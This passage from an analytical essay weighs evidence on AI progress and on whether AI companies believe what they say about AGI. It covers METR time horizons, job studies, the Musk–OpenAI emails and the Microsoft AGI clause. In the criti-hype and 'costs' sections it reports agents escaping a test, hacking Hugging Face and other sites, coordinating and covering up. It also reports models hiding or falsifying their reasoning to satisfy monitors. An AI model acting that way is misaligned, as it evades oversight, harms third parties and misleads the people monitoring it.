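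According to The Rundown AI, METR also studied Anthropic as a whole and found that its models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, though, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. The two METR studies support the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but they don't establish that the research could continue without people.

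### The length of task that AI can finish

METR is best known for its chart of "time horizons", which believers often cite as evidence that AGI is near. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. METR gives models a large set of software tasks, then fits a curve to their successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

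P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1 and the horizon were eight hours, the model would succeed at 80 percent of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. A model with a one-week horizon would likewise fail at half of week-long tasks, so the horizon isn't a measure of how long a model can safely work unsupervised.

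METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4's time horizon at about three and a half minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the leading models' time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

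The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. The estimate for Opus 4.5 had a range of 170 to 729 minutes, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

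The same proportional increase in task length also doesn't represent the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than those taking thirty. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress on the chart look more impressive than it was, but it doesn't inflate the recent progress.

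In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also tried tasks that call for judgement for their November update. METR staff scored new AI tests that the models had designed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. The article also says that staff found none of the designs useful, which seems harsher than the rating. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

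The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that extrapolating the chart has badly misled forecasters. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those Naam calculates for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for Google. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents were that reliable only on tasks that take a person up to about twelve minutes.

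Part of this gap may come from the tasks. Testers check that a benchmark task is possible and that its instructions are complete, whereas a busy researcher may ask an agent for something impossible or forget to mention an essential file. A new employee would fail some of those requests too, but a good one would ask what the researcher meant or find the missing file, so the gap still reveals a weakness that matters for AGI. Naam's figures count against predictions that AI will soon do years of research alone, but they don't show that progress has stopped, since OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

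### Effects outside the laboratory

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. The finding fits the view of AI as a normal technology, whose benefits depend on the work around it. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do, because a firm that let AI write code but kept people in charge of releases would get the same result even if the AI could have handled both.

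Studies of AI's effect on employment have had mixed findings. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread loss of jobs, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number employed. According to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and young people in Canada were also having trouble in jobs with little exposure to AI.

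The Canadian result is a reason for caution about the other two. If hiring of young people falls everywhere, something other than AI is probably responsible for at least part of the decline. Employers may also stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to replace them, whether or not it can. If AI could replace office workers in general and firms had fully adopted it, it should have affected workers of all ages, but these studies do not find that. Their findings fit either a system that does some junior tasks well or a more capable one that firms have barely begun to use.

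Errors on simple questions are more direct evidence of unevenness. Before the November 2026 US elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting. NPR (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that 14 percent of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got similar results on the ordinary website.

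An election clerk who knew nothing about complexity theory would do much better on these questions, which require current local information more than reasoning. A brilliant mathematician might also get them wrong from memory, but would probably know that the rules might have changed and look them up. Anthropic also made the model that found the 3-SAT algorithm, so this is a good example for critics who distrust the comparison between a model and an educated adult.

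### Past predictions

Early AI researchers were much too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997. Computers had also proved some new theorems by then, but the results of 2026 are the first to settle the prediction about theorems beyond argument. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon went further and predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Machines still cannot do all of that work.

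Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in *Computation* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the quotation. Even without it, he and Simon were wrong by decades, though they knew as much about AI as anyone at the time.

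Sceptics have underestimated what language models can learn from text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reported that GPT-2 could not correctly complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained purely on text could. The same year, OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained purely on text, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly.

Yann LeCun made a similar claim in a podcast interview in January 2022. He thought that a language model, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explained this. Models could answer questions about this example within about a year. LeCun's wider argument, that text alone is a poor way to learn how the physical world works, doesn't depend on the example and could still be right.

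Gary Marcus has a better record on some points. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still often make up falsehoods, and far more capable models still do so in 2026. He also listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, and the Lean proofs of 2026 make that prediction look doubtful. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which mathematical proofs do not test.

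In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. This forecast was too cautious, since AI systems made very significant discoveries in mathematics within a year.

These cases are a selection, and someone could choose others to make either side look better. A missed date, such as Simon's, doesn't show that the thing is impossible, but a single success refutes a claim that a kind of model can never do something. The sceptics whose predictions have been most accurate said that a fault would persist or that progress would take a long time, without declaring a task impossible.

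### What researchers expected of scaling

The most quoted survey on whether current methods will lead to AGI is now mainly of historical interest. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published it in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The AI Now Institute cited that figure in its case against the industry.

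The respondents answered before most of the results of 2026, and before developers had trained agents on long tasks at close to the present scale. It is unclear how much those agents are scaled-up versions of "current approaches" and how much they are something new. Someone who gave the majority answer could therefore accept every proof of 2026 without admitting a mistake, especially since nobody had settled what would count as AGI. Still, the survey showed that confidence in scaling was far from universal among AI researchers while company leaders were announcing that they knew how to build AGI.

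In the newer survey, from spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive, not whether scaling would produce it. The panel also answered before the autumn's results, so neither survey shows what researchers think now.

### Hassabis's 1911 test

The mathematical results of 2026 all addressed questions that people had already posed, in some cases with a prize attached. Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that would demand more than answering an existing question. A system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity.

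The date is well chosen because key ideas and evidence behind general relativity already existed. Einstein had realised in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no gravity. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the mathematics of curved spaces in the 1850s. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. But in 1911 Einstein still predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by about half the right angle. He reached the right answer in 1915, after concluding that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

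The test would be unusually easy to mark, since the system's theory should account for Mercury's 43 arcseconds and predict twice Einstein's 1911 figure for the bending of starlight. Running it fairly would be much harder. The developers would have to keep every later text out of the training data, including modern introductions to old books. The text that survives from before 1911 is also tiny compared with what companies now use, so a system might fail because it had too little training data. The testers, who know the answer, would also struggle to word the request. If they asked for a theory of gravity in which space and time curve, they would give away the most important idea. If they asked only for something interesting about physics, the system might make a different discovery that nobody recognised.

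Passing the test would be strong evidence of a breakthrough in one sense of the word, because the machine itself would have found a new way to understand the world. The 2026 proofs come closer to this than people sometimes admit. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, contains a completely new construction. But the AI started with a statement to prove. Einstein had no such statement, and part of his achievement was seeing what a theory of gravity needed to explain.

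A failure would reveal much less, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed to find general relativity despite having general intelligence in the ordinary sense. The test therefore suits claims about scientific originality better than claims about AGI, which must also be able to keep a company's books and tell a voter where to vote.

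## Whether AI companies believe what they say about AGI

Executives might predict AGI to impress investors whether or not they believe in it, so public statements are poor evidence of what AI companies believe. Private messages are better evidence, particularly if people wrote them before they had anything to sell. In spring 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, heard about such messages in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

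### The founders' emails

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. They answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), they also argued that Musk was suing because he couldn't have sole control.

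The quarrel about control began in 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit laboratory about three years away from selling its first product. Work on a program that played the video game Dota had convinced the founders that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power. In July, Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, wrote that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially. He thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion worth of hardware, according to an email that OpenAI later published. A nonprofit was unlikely to raise that much, so the founders discussed setting up a for-profit company, which Musk and Altman both wanted to run.

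On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as Futurism reported. Musk had said he was afraid that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind would create an AGI dictatorship. Brockman and Sutskever shared that fear, and so they thought it "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator", according to the text in *OpenAI email archives*. They also had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgement, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", as quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

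In the excerpt of the email in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they also admitted that the prospect of making money within a few years had kept them from pressing the question of control. They compared this to AI experts neglecting safety "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". Musk replied the same day that he had had enough. He later suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, and left the board in 2018.

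Much of this correspondence had come out before the trial, in court filings and on OpenAI's website. The trial added sworn testimony, including Altman's statement that the founders didn't think AGI could be "under the control of any one person".

After three weeks of evidence and two hours of discussion, the nine jurors found only that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge said there was substantial evidence for the finding. Musk said he would appeal. No court has ruled on whether the founders broke a promise, and nobody asked the jury to decide whether the founders believed in AGI.

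The emails are good evidence that OpenAI's founders believed what they said about AGI. Brockman and Sutskever were writing to their partners, with no investors or journalists reading, and people rarely argue about who might use AGI to become a dictator if they don't believe it can be built. They also appealed to Musk's fear of Hassabis to persuade him, which would have been pointless if they had thought he was pretending.

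But everyone who warned against one-man control also had something to gain from doing so. Brockman and Sutskever would have more power if Musk had less, and Altman was Musk's rival for the top job. Founders of restaurants and software firms fight over control too, so the fight by itself shows little about whether these four men believed what they said about AGI. The wording of their emails suggests that they did.

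Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI governance, asked in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, "Does anybody really believe that love of humanity is driving any of this?" He answered that the motive was power. He may be right, but people who want power over AGI can also believe in it, since people fight hardest for things they think are valuable. The emails therefore count equally against the theory that OpenAI's founders made up the prospect of AGI to sell a product and the theory that they cared only about humanity.

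What four men believed in 2017 is weaker evidence about a company in 2026. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion, which gives him a reason to keep believing in AGI, or to keep saying that he does. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, report that around the middle of 2023 Sutskever was privately telling members of his staff that they would need protection once they had created AGI. Leaders may exaggerate to inspire a team, but it seems unlikely that he would invent a bunker for that purpose.

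Sincere people can also be wrong. OpenAI has since planned to spend many times Sutskever's $10 billion figure, and people still dispute whether anyone has built AGI.

### Criti-hype and the dispute of September 2026

Many critics think AI companies are advertising when they warn of human extinction. This is usually called "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was describing critics of technology, who, as Horning explains in *The postman always rings twice*, produce criti-hype when they take developers' extravagant claims at face value. Someone who warns that a company's advertisements can control voters' minds, for instance, repeats what the company tells its advertisers. In 2026 writers applied the word to warnings from inside the industry. This changes the accusation,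 because a company that warns about its own product might be spreading hype on purpose, not by mistake as an outside critic does.

The argument became public after some alarming incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had taken part, used message boards they built for themselves to plan the attack, and tried to cover it up. Anthropic and Meta then reported break-ins by their own agents, according to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026).

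On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Two days later the post had 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that more senior people at AI companies generally worried more. Newport quotes both in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people* and remarks that they were describing a weapon of mass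 destruction but had no interest in stopping work on it.

The socialist writer Richard Seymour first called the risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. In a longer, more careful argument, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are speaking in good faith. He argues that the warning works as a sales pitch anyway, because it implies that a technology that could destroy everyone must also be worth an enormous share of society's resources. He says it also gives worried people a reason to keep building AI, since worse people will build it if they don't.

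Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, is more interested in who benefits from the story. In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026), he argues that it leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". The science writer Philip Ball thinks the industry has told the story so successfully that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that journalists rarely ask where such claims come from. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* answered "Wow. Oh my god." when Geoffrey Hinton said that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

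Ball has a point about Hubinger's 10 percent estimate. It wasn't based on past cases, since there are none, and an interviewer could reasonably have asked how he arrived at it. But this objection doesn't show whether Hubinger believes the estimate. By October, the leading critics were no longer accusing the researchers of lying. Seymour accepted that they meant what they said, and Ball seemed to think even their employers were sincere.

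Leigh Phillips, another writer on the left, replied in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that AI can be dangerous even if companies hype it. Phillips concedes that suspicion is reasonable after the hype about cryptocurrency and the Metaverse, but says that many of the people who ask for precautions have no shares to promote. Examples include Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about the danger to banks' systems, and the British government's AI Security Institute. The AI researcher David Krueger made a similar argument to Canadian MPs. According to openparliament.ca, he called the idea that the warnings are a corporate stunt "demonstrably false", because researchers were worried about extinction decades before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate the danger to promote their products.

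These replies establish that the companies didn't invent the fear, but the companies may still make use of it. The people Phillips cites also don't all have the same danger in mind. A central banker who worries about attacks on payment systems isn't predicting extinction, although Phillips's point is that AI could be very dangerous without killing everyone.

Seymour also argues that the danger is unreal, because a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and people who fear AI mistake a convenient way of describing its behaviour for its cause. But a system doesn't need goals in any deep sense to do damage. A heat-seeking missile has no inner life and still hits aircraft. Whether or not the agents that attacked Hugging Face had goals of their own, they coordinated with one another and disobeyed their instructions.

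If the warnings are advertising, they are risky advertising, because they can invite regulation. Within days of Coxon's post, members of Congress were hearing new demands for regulation, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observes that companies have issued their warnings while raising record amounts of capital. This shows that the warnings haven't scared investors away, but it doesn't show that they attracted them. Nvidia and Meta have also drawn huge investment while talking much less about extinction.

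OpenAI acknowledged its agents' attack on a German wiki only after Reuters had reported it, and described their raid on RubyGems, a store of code that many programmers rely on, as "benign". If the company treated danger as advertising, it would presumably have boasted about both. Critics can answer that warning of a vast, distant danger makes a company look important, while admitting to a present and embarrassing one brings lawsuits. That answer fits the facts, and it suggests that how candid companies are about small failures that have already happened is a better test of their sincerity than their warnings.

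### Conduct that costs something and conduct that pays

What people have given up because of their beliefs is more useful evidence than their warnings, since anyone can issue a warning. A researcher who leaves a leading AI company gives up a high salary and usually some shares. Futrelle reports that besides Coxon, two researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, announced within days that they were leaving to work at METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Doyle lists earlier departures, including Hinton's from Google in 2023. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards team at Anthropic, quit in February 2026, planning to study poetry rather than take a better-paid job in AI.

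These people probably meant what they said. But a resignation is evidence of what the person resigning believes, and most of them complained that their employers had not acted on the danger. Leaving also isn't always a sacrifice, since a well-known critic can find other work. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within weeks. The same fear can also lead people towards the companies. Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, said in September that "most people could die". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he announced at the same time that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit.

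A person who believes AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction might still keep building it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 12 percent if a careless rival builds superintelligence first, and 9 percent if the researcher's own company does. If somebody is certain to build it, helping the company win lowers the risk. But suppose the company's presence in the race also makes everyone hurry, which adds five percentage points whoever wins. The risk is then 14 percent even if the company wins, compared with 12 percent if it had stayed out. The argument for staying therefore depends on how much the company speeds up its rivals. Well-paid researchers have a financial reason to hope that this effect is small, though their hope can still be sincere.

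Companies also forgo revenue when they hold back a finished model. This became a practical question in November. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). According to the article, the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

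Some of Mills's sources thought the problem had a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

People who talk to a reporter anonymously get no publicity and risk losing their jobs, so their fear is probably real. But two dozen sources are not a representative sample of two large companies, and contented employees have less reason to call a journalist. The report is also better evidence of what employees believe than of what executives believe, and some of those employees distrust the executives. Staff may believe in a danger that leaders discount, or the reverse, and then asking what "the company" believes is misleading.

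OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Delaying its own work while rivals carry on would show that a company is sincere, but outsiders would need to know how long the delay lasted and what the company gave up before giving it much weight.

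A company can benefit from withholding a model. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to write propaganda and spam. Newspapers reported on a program supposedly too dangerous to publish, and OpenAI released the full version nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Its caution may have been genuine, but it was also good publicity. Withholding a powerful model also brings a more serious advantage, because the company can use it for its own research and its competitors cannot. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought an AI-enabled coup would be more likely if only a few people had access to the most capable systems. A company might create that condition even if it withheld a model out of real concern for safety.

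Requests for regulation are similarly ambiguous. Altman has praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Amodei has written about slowing the pace at the frontier. Limits that bind everyone would disadvantage a leading company less than slowing down alone, and might protect its lead. A sincere executive would still have good reason to prefer them, since stopping alone could let a competitor take the lead. Public support for limits is therefore weak evidence either way, unless the company also lobbies for them when a particular bill comes to a vote.

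Spending on computing power is also weaker evidence than it looks that AI companies believe what they say about AGI. The companies have spent sums that make sense if AGI is near, but much of the money comes from investors, and the same data centres can run profitable chatbots. The spending does suggest that the companies or their investors expect AI to be very valuable, which is a much more modest belief than expecting AGI.

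### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics who make the charge of criti-hype usually also claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from biased software, lost jobs and other harms that AI is already causing. O'Sullivan makes this claim about legislators without much evidence. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of it on ordinary people.

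Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe three online experiments with 10,800 participants in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments took place between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and published their hypotheses in advance.

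Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. They showed others five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and showed a control group none. To keep differences in tone from affecting the answers, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. In the first experiment, they then asked participants to rate how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, but this question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be. The second experiment therefore measured likelihood and impact separately, and the third used all the measures.

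The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. If they distracted people, the figures for immediate harms should be negative.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12* |
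| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so at the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four would appear to succeed by chance even if all of them were false.

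The headlines made people more worried about AI's capacity for catastrophe. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms was a fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of those harms, which narrowly missed the corrected threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). The larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

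Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, but their title slightly overstates their results, because failing to find a consistent effect doesn't show that there is none. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. People can rate two dangers as serious without choosing between them, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. A legislature could spend a whole session on superintelligence while voters worried as much as ever about their jobs. The study therefore counts against the claim that extinction warnings make the public complacent about present harms, but it doesn't test O'Sullivan's claim about legislators. It also took place two years before Coxon's post reached its enormous audience.

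### Why sincerity does not settle the power claim

The power claim is about the effects of talk about AGI, which can be the same whether or not the speaker believes it, as long as listeners do. If a minister gives a company a subsidy because its chief executive says AGI is near, the company gets the money even if the executive is lying. A sincere executive may get a larger subsidy, because people are usually more convincing when they believe what they are saying.

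Believing in AGI can also make people more willing to take control. Someone who expects AGI to decide the future of humanity, and who trusts few other people with it, has a strong reason to want to be in charge. The 2017 quarrel among OpenAI's founders looks very much like an example of this. Musk's partners came to fear that he would become a dictator, as he feared Hassabis would.

Some writers who think that superintelligence is a fantasy therefore worry more about sincere believers than about cynics. A cynic would abandon the project when it stopped making money, while a believer might continue at other people's expense. *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* states the view of Cal Newport, a computer scientist who calls those harms worrying but entirely avoidable.

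Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, who are as hostile to the industry as Seymour, think critics spend too much effort exposing hype. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, they point to visas that the authorities have revoked because AI tools flagged what someone had said. Losing a visa does the same harm whether the software's makers exaggerated its abilities or described them honestly. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies should have such power over the future, whether or not extinction is a real prospect.

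The right remedy depends partly on whether executives are sincere. If they were lying to investors about AGI, the laws against fraud would cover much of the problem, and exposing the lie might be enough. Those laws are of little use against an honest person with too much power, which calls for limits on what any one person can do. Altman said in court that AGI shouldn't be under one person's control "no matter how good their intents are". Brockman and Sutskever had reasoned the same way in 2017. They objected to a structure that would have let Musk become a dictator if he chose to, without accusing him of planning to.

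## How the AGI label is used in contracts, markets and politics

Two years after OpenAI's founders fell out over who would control AGI, the company wrote the term into its contract with Microsoft. For nearly seven years, Microsoft would have lost valuable rights if it had been established that AGI existed, so the contract shows how people treat the label when they can lose money over it. Chip sellers, presidents and senators also use the label, but much less depends on how they define it.

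### The AGI clause

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that Microsoft was investing in it. OpenAI needed the money for computing power. It thought that building a product to earn money would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead. Under one clause of the deal, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI built AGI. Willison (2026) traces this clause from the first announcement to its disappearance in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

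The only public definition of AGI came from OpenAI's charter, which described systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI later explained that its own nonprofit board would decide when a system met that definition. Investors were meant to profit from ordinary products, while AGI would be reserved for the nonprofit's mission. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board sending the investors a cheque for their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to helping humanity. OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration that its own board would make, while Microsoft stood to lose, and a court would have struggled to apply the charter's wording.

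In 2023 the companies agreed on a more definite definition, which they didn't disclose. The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms in December 2024 from documents OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, one of those investors, because it could not lose its licence until the technology was capable of repaying it. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, so it was unlikely to meet the test soon.

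The figure makes sense as a condition for ending an investor's rights, but it is a poor measure of what a machine can do. If several companies built equally capable AGIs and undercut one another until their prices barely covered their costs, the systems might all fail to qualify. A very successful program for placing advertisements could qualify without being able to do anything else.

OpenAI (2025), in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, announced new terms on 28 October of that year. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement gave no definition for the experts to apply, and didn't explain who would choose them. Verification would have had these effects:

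- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it could otherwise keep until 2030.
- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would lose its exclusive right to provide the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

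The last of these was a large concession to Microsoft, which would have lost its rights to those models under the original clause. Microsoft also won permission to pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so, a limit on computing power would apply until OpenAI declared AGI, so even Microsoft had something to gain from a declaration.

OpenAI had more to gain. Press reports put the revenue share at 20 percent. If OpenAI had sales of $30 billion a year, for example, it would owe Microsoft $6 billion, so verification a year earlier might have saved it roughly that much. Microsoft therefore had good reason to want someone other than OpenAI to make the decision.

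On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether anyone had achieved it, remained the same. Two months later they dropped both. Under the new agreement, announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI still owes Microsoft the same share of its revenue until the end of 2030, but only up to a maximum sum. The companies describe these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider.

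| Date | How AGI would be established | Who would gain from a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | By OpenAI, under its charter | OpenAI, which could withhold the technology from Microsoft |
| 2023 (reported December 2024) | By systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI, but only once its technology could repay Microsoft and the other early investors |
| October 2025 | By OpenAI's declaration and an expert panel's verification | Mainly OpenAI, which would stop sharing revenue |
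| February 2026 | Same as October 2025 | Same as October 2025 |
| April 2026 | No procedure announced | Neither company, as far as the published terms show |

Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies. Greg Brockman confirmed in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger.

This history gives some support to the claim that AGI is a story that justifies concentrating power. The contractual meaning of AGI changed through bargaining, and no scientific discovery prompted the changes. But the changes did not consistently favour OpenAI, which had the most to gain from loose use of the word. Each new version made it harder for OpenAI to profit from declaring that it had achieved AGI, and the last removed the reward for doing so.

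The removal of the clause also doesn't show that either company had stopped believing in AGI. A company that thought the term was meaningless would want it out of a contract, but so would one that expected AGI in 2028 and wanted to avoid a lawsuit over whether it had arrived. OpenAI gave up the chance of an early end to its payments in return for a cap on them and more freedom to choose its partners. How much it gave up depends on how likely it thought early verification was, which the published terms don't show.

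### Announcements that AGI has arrived

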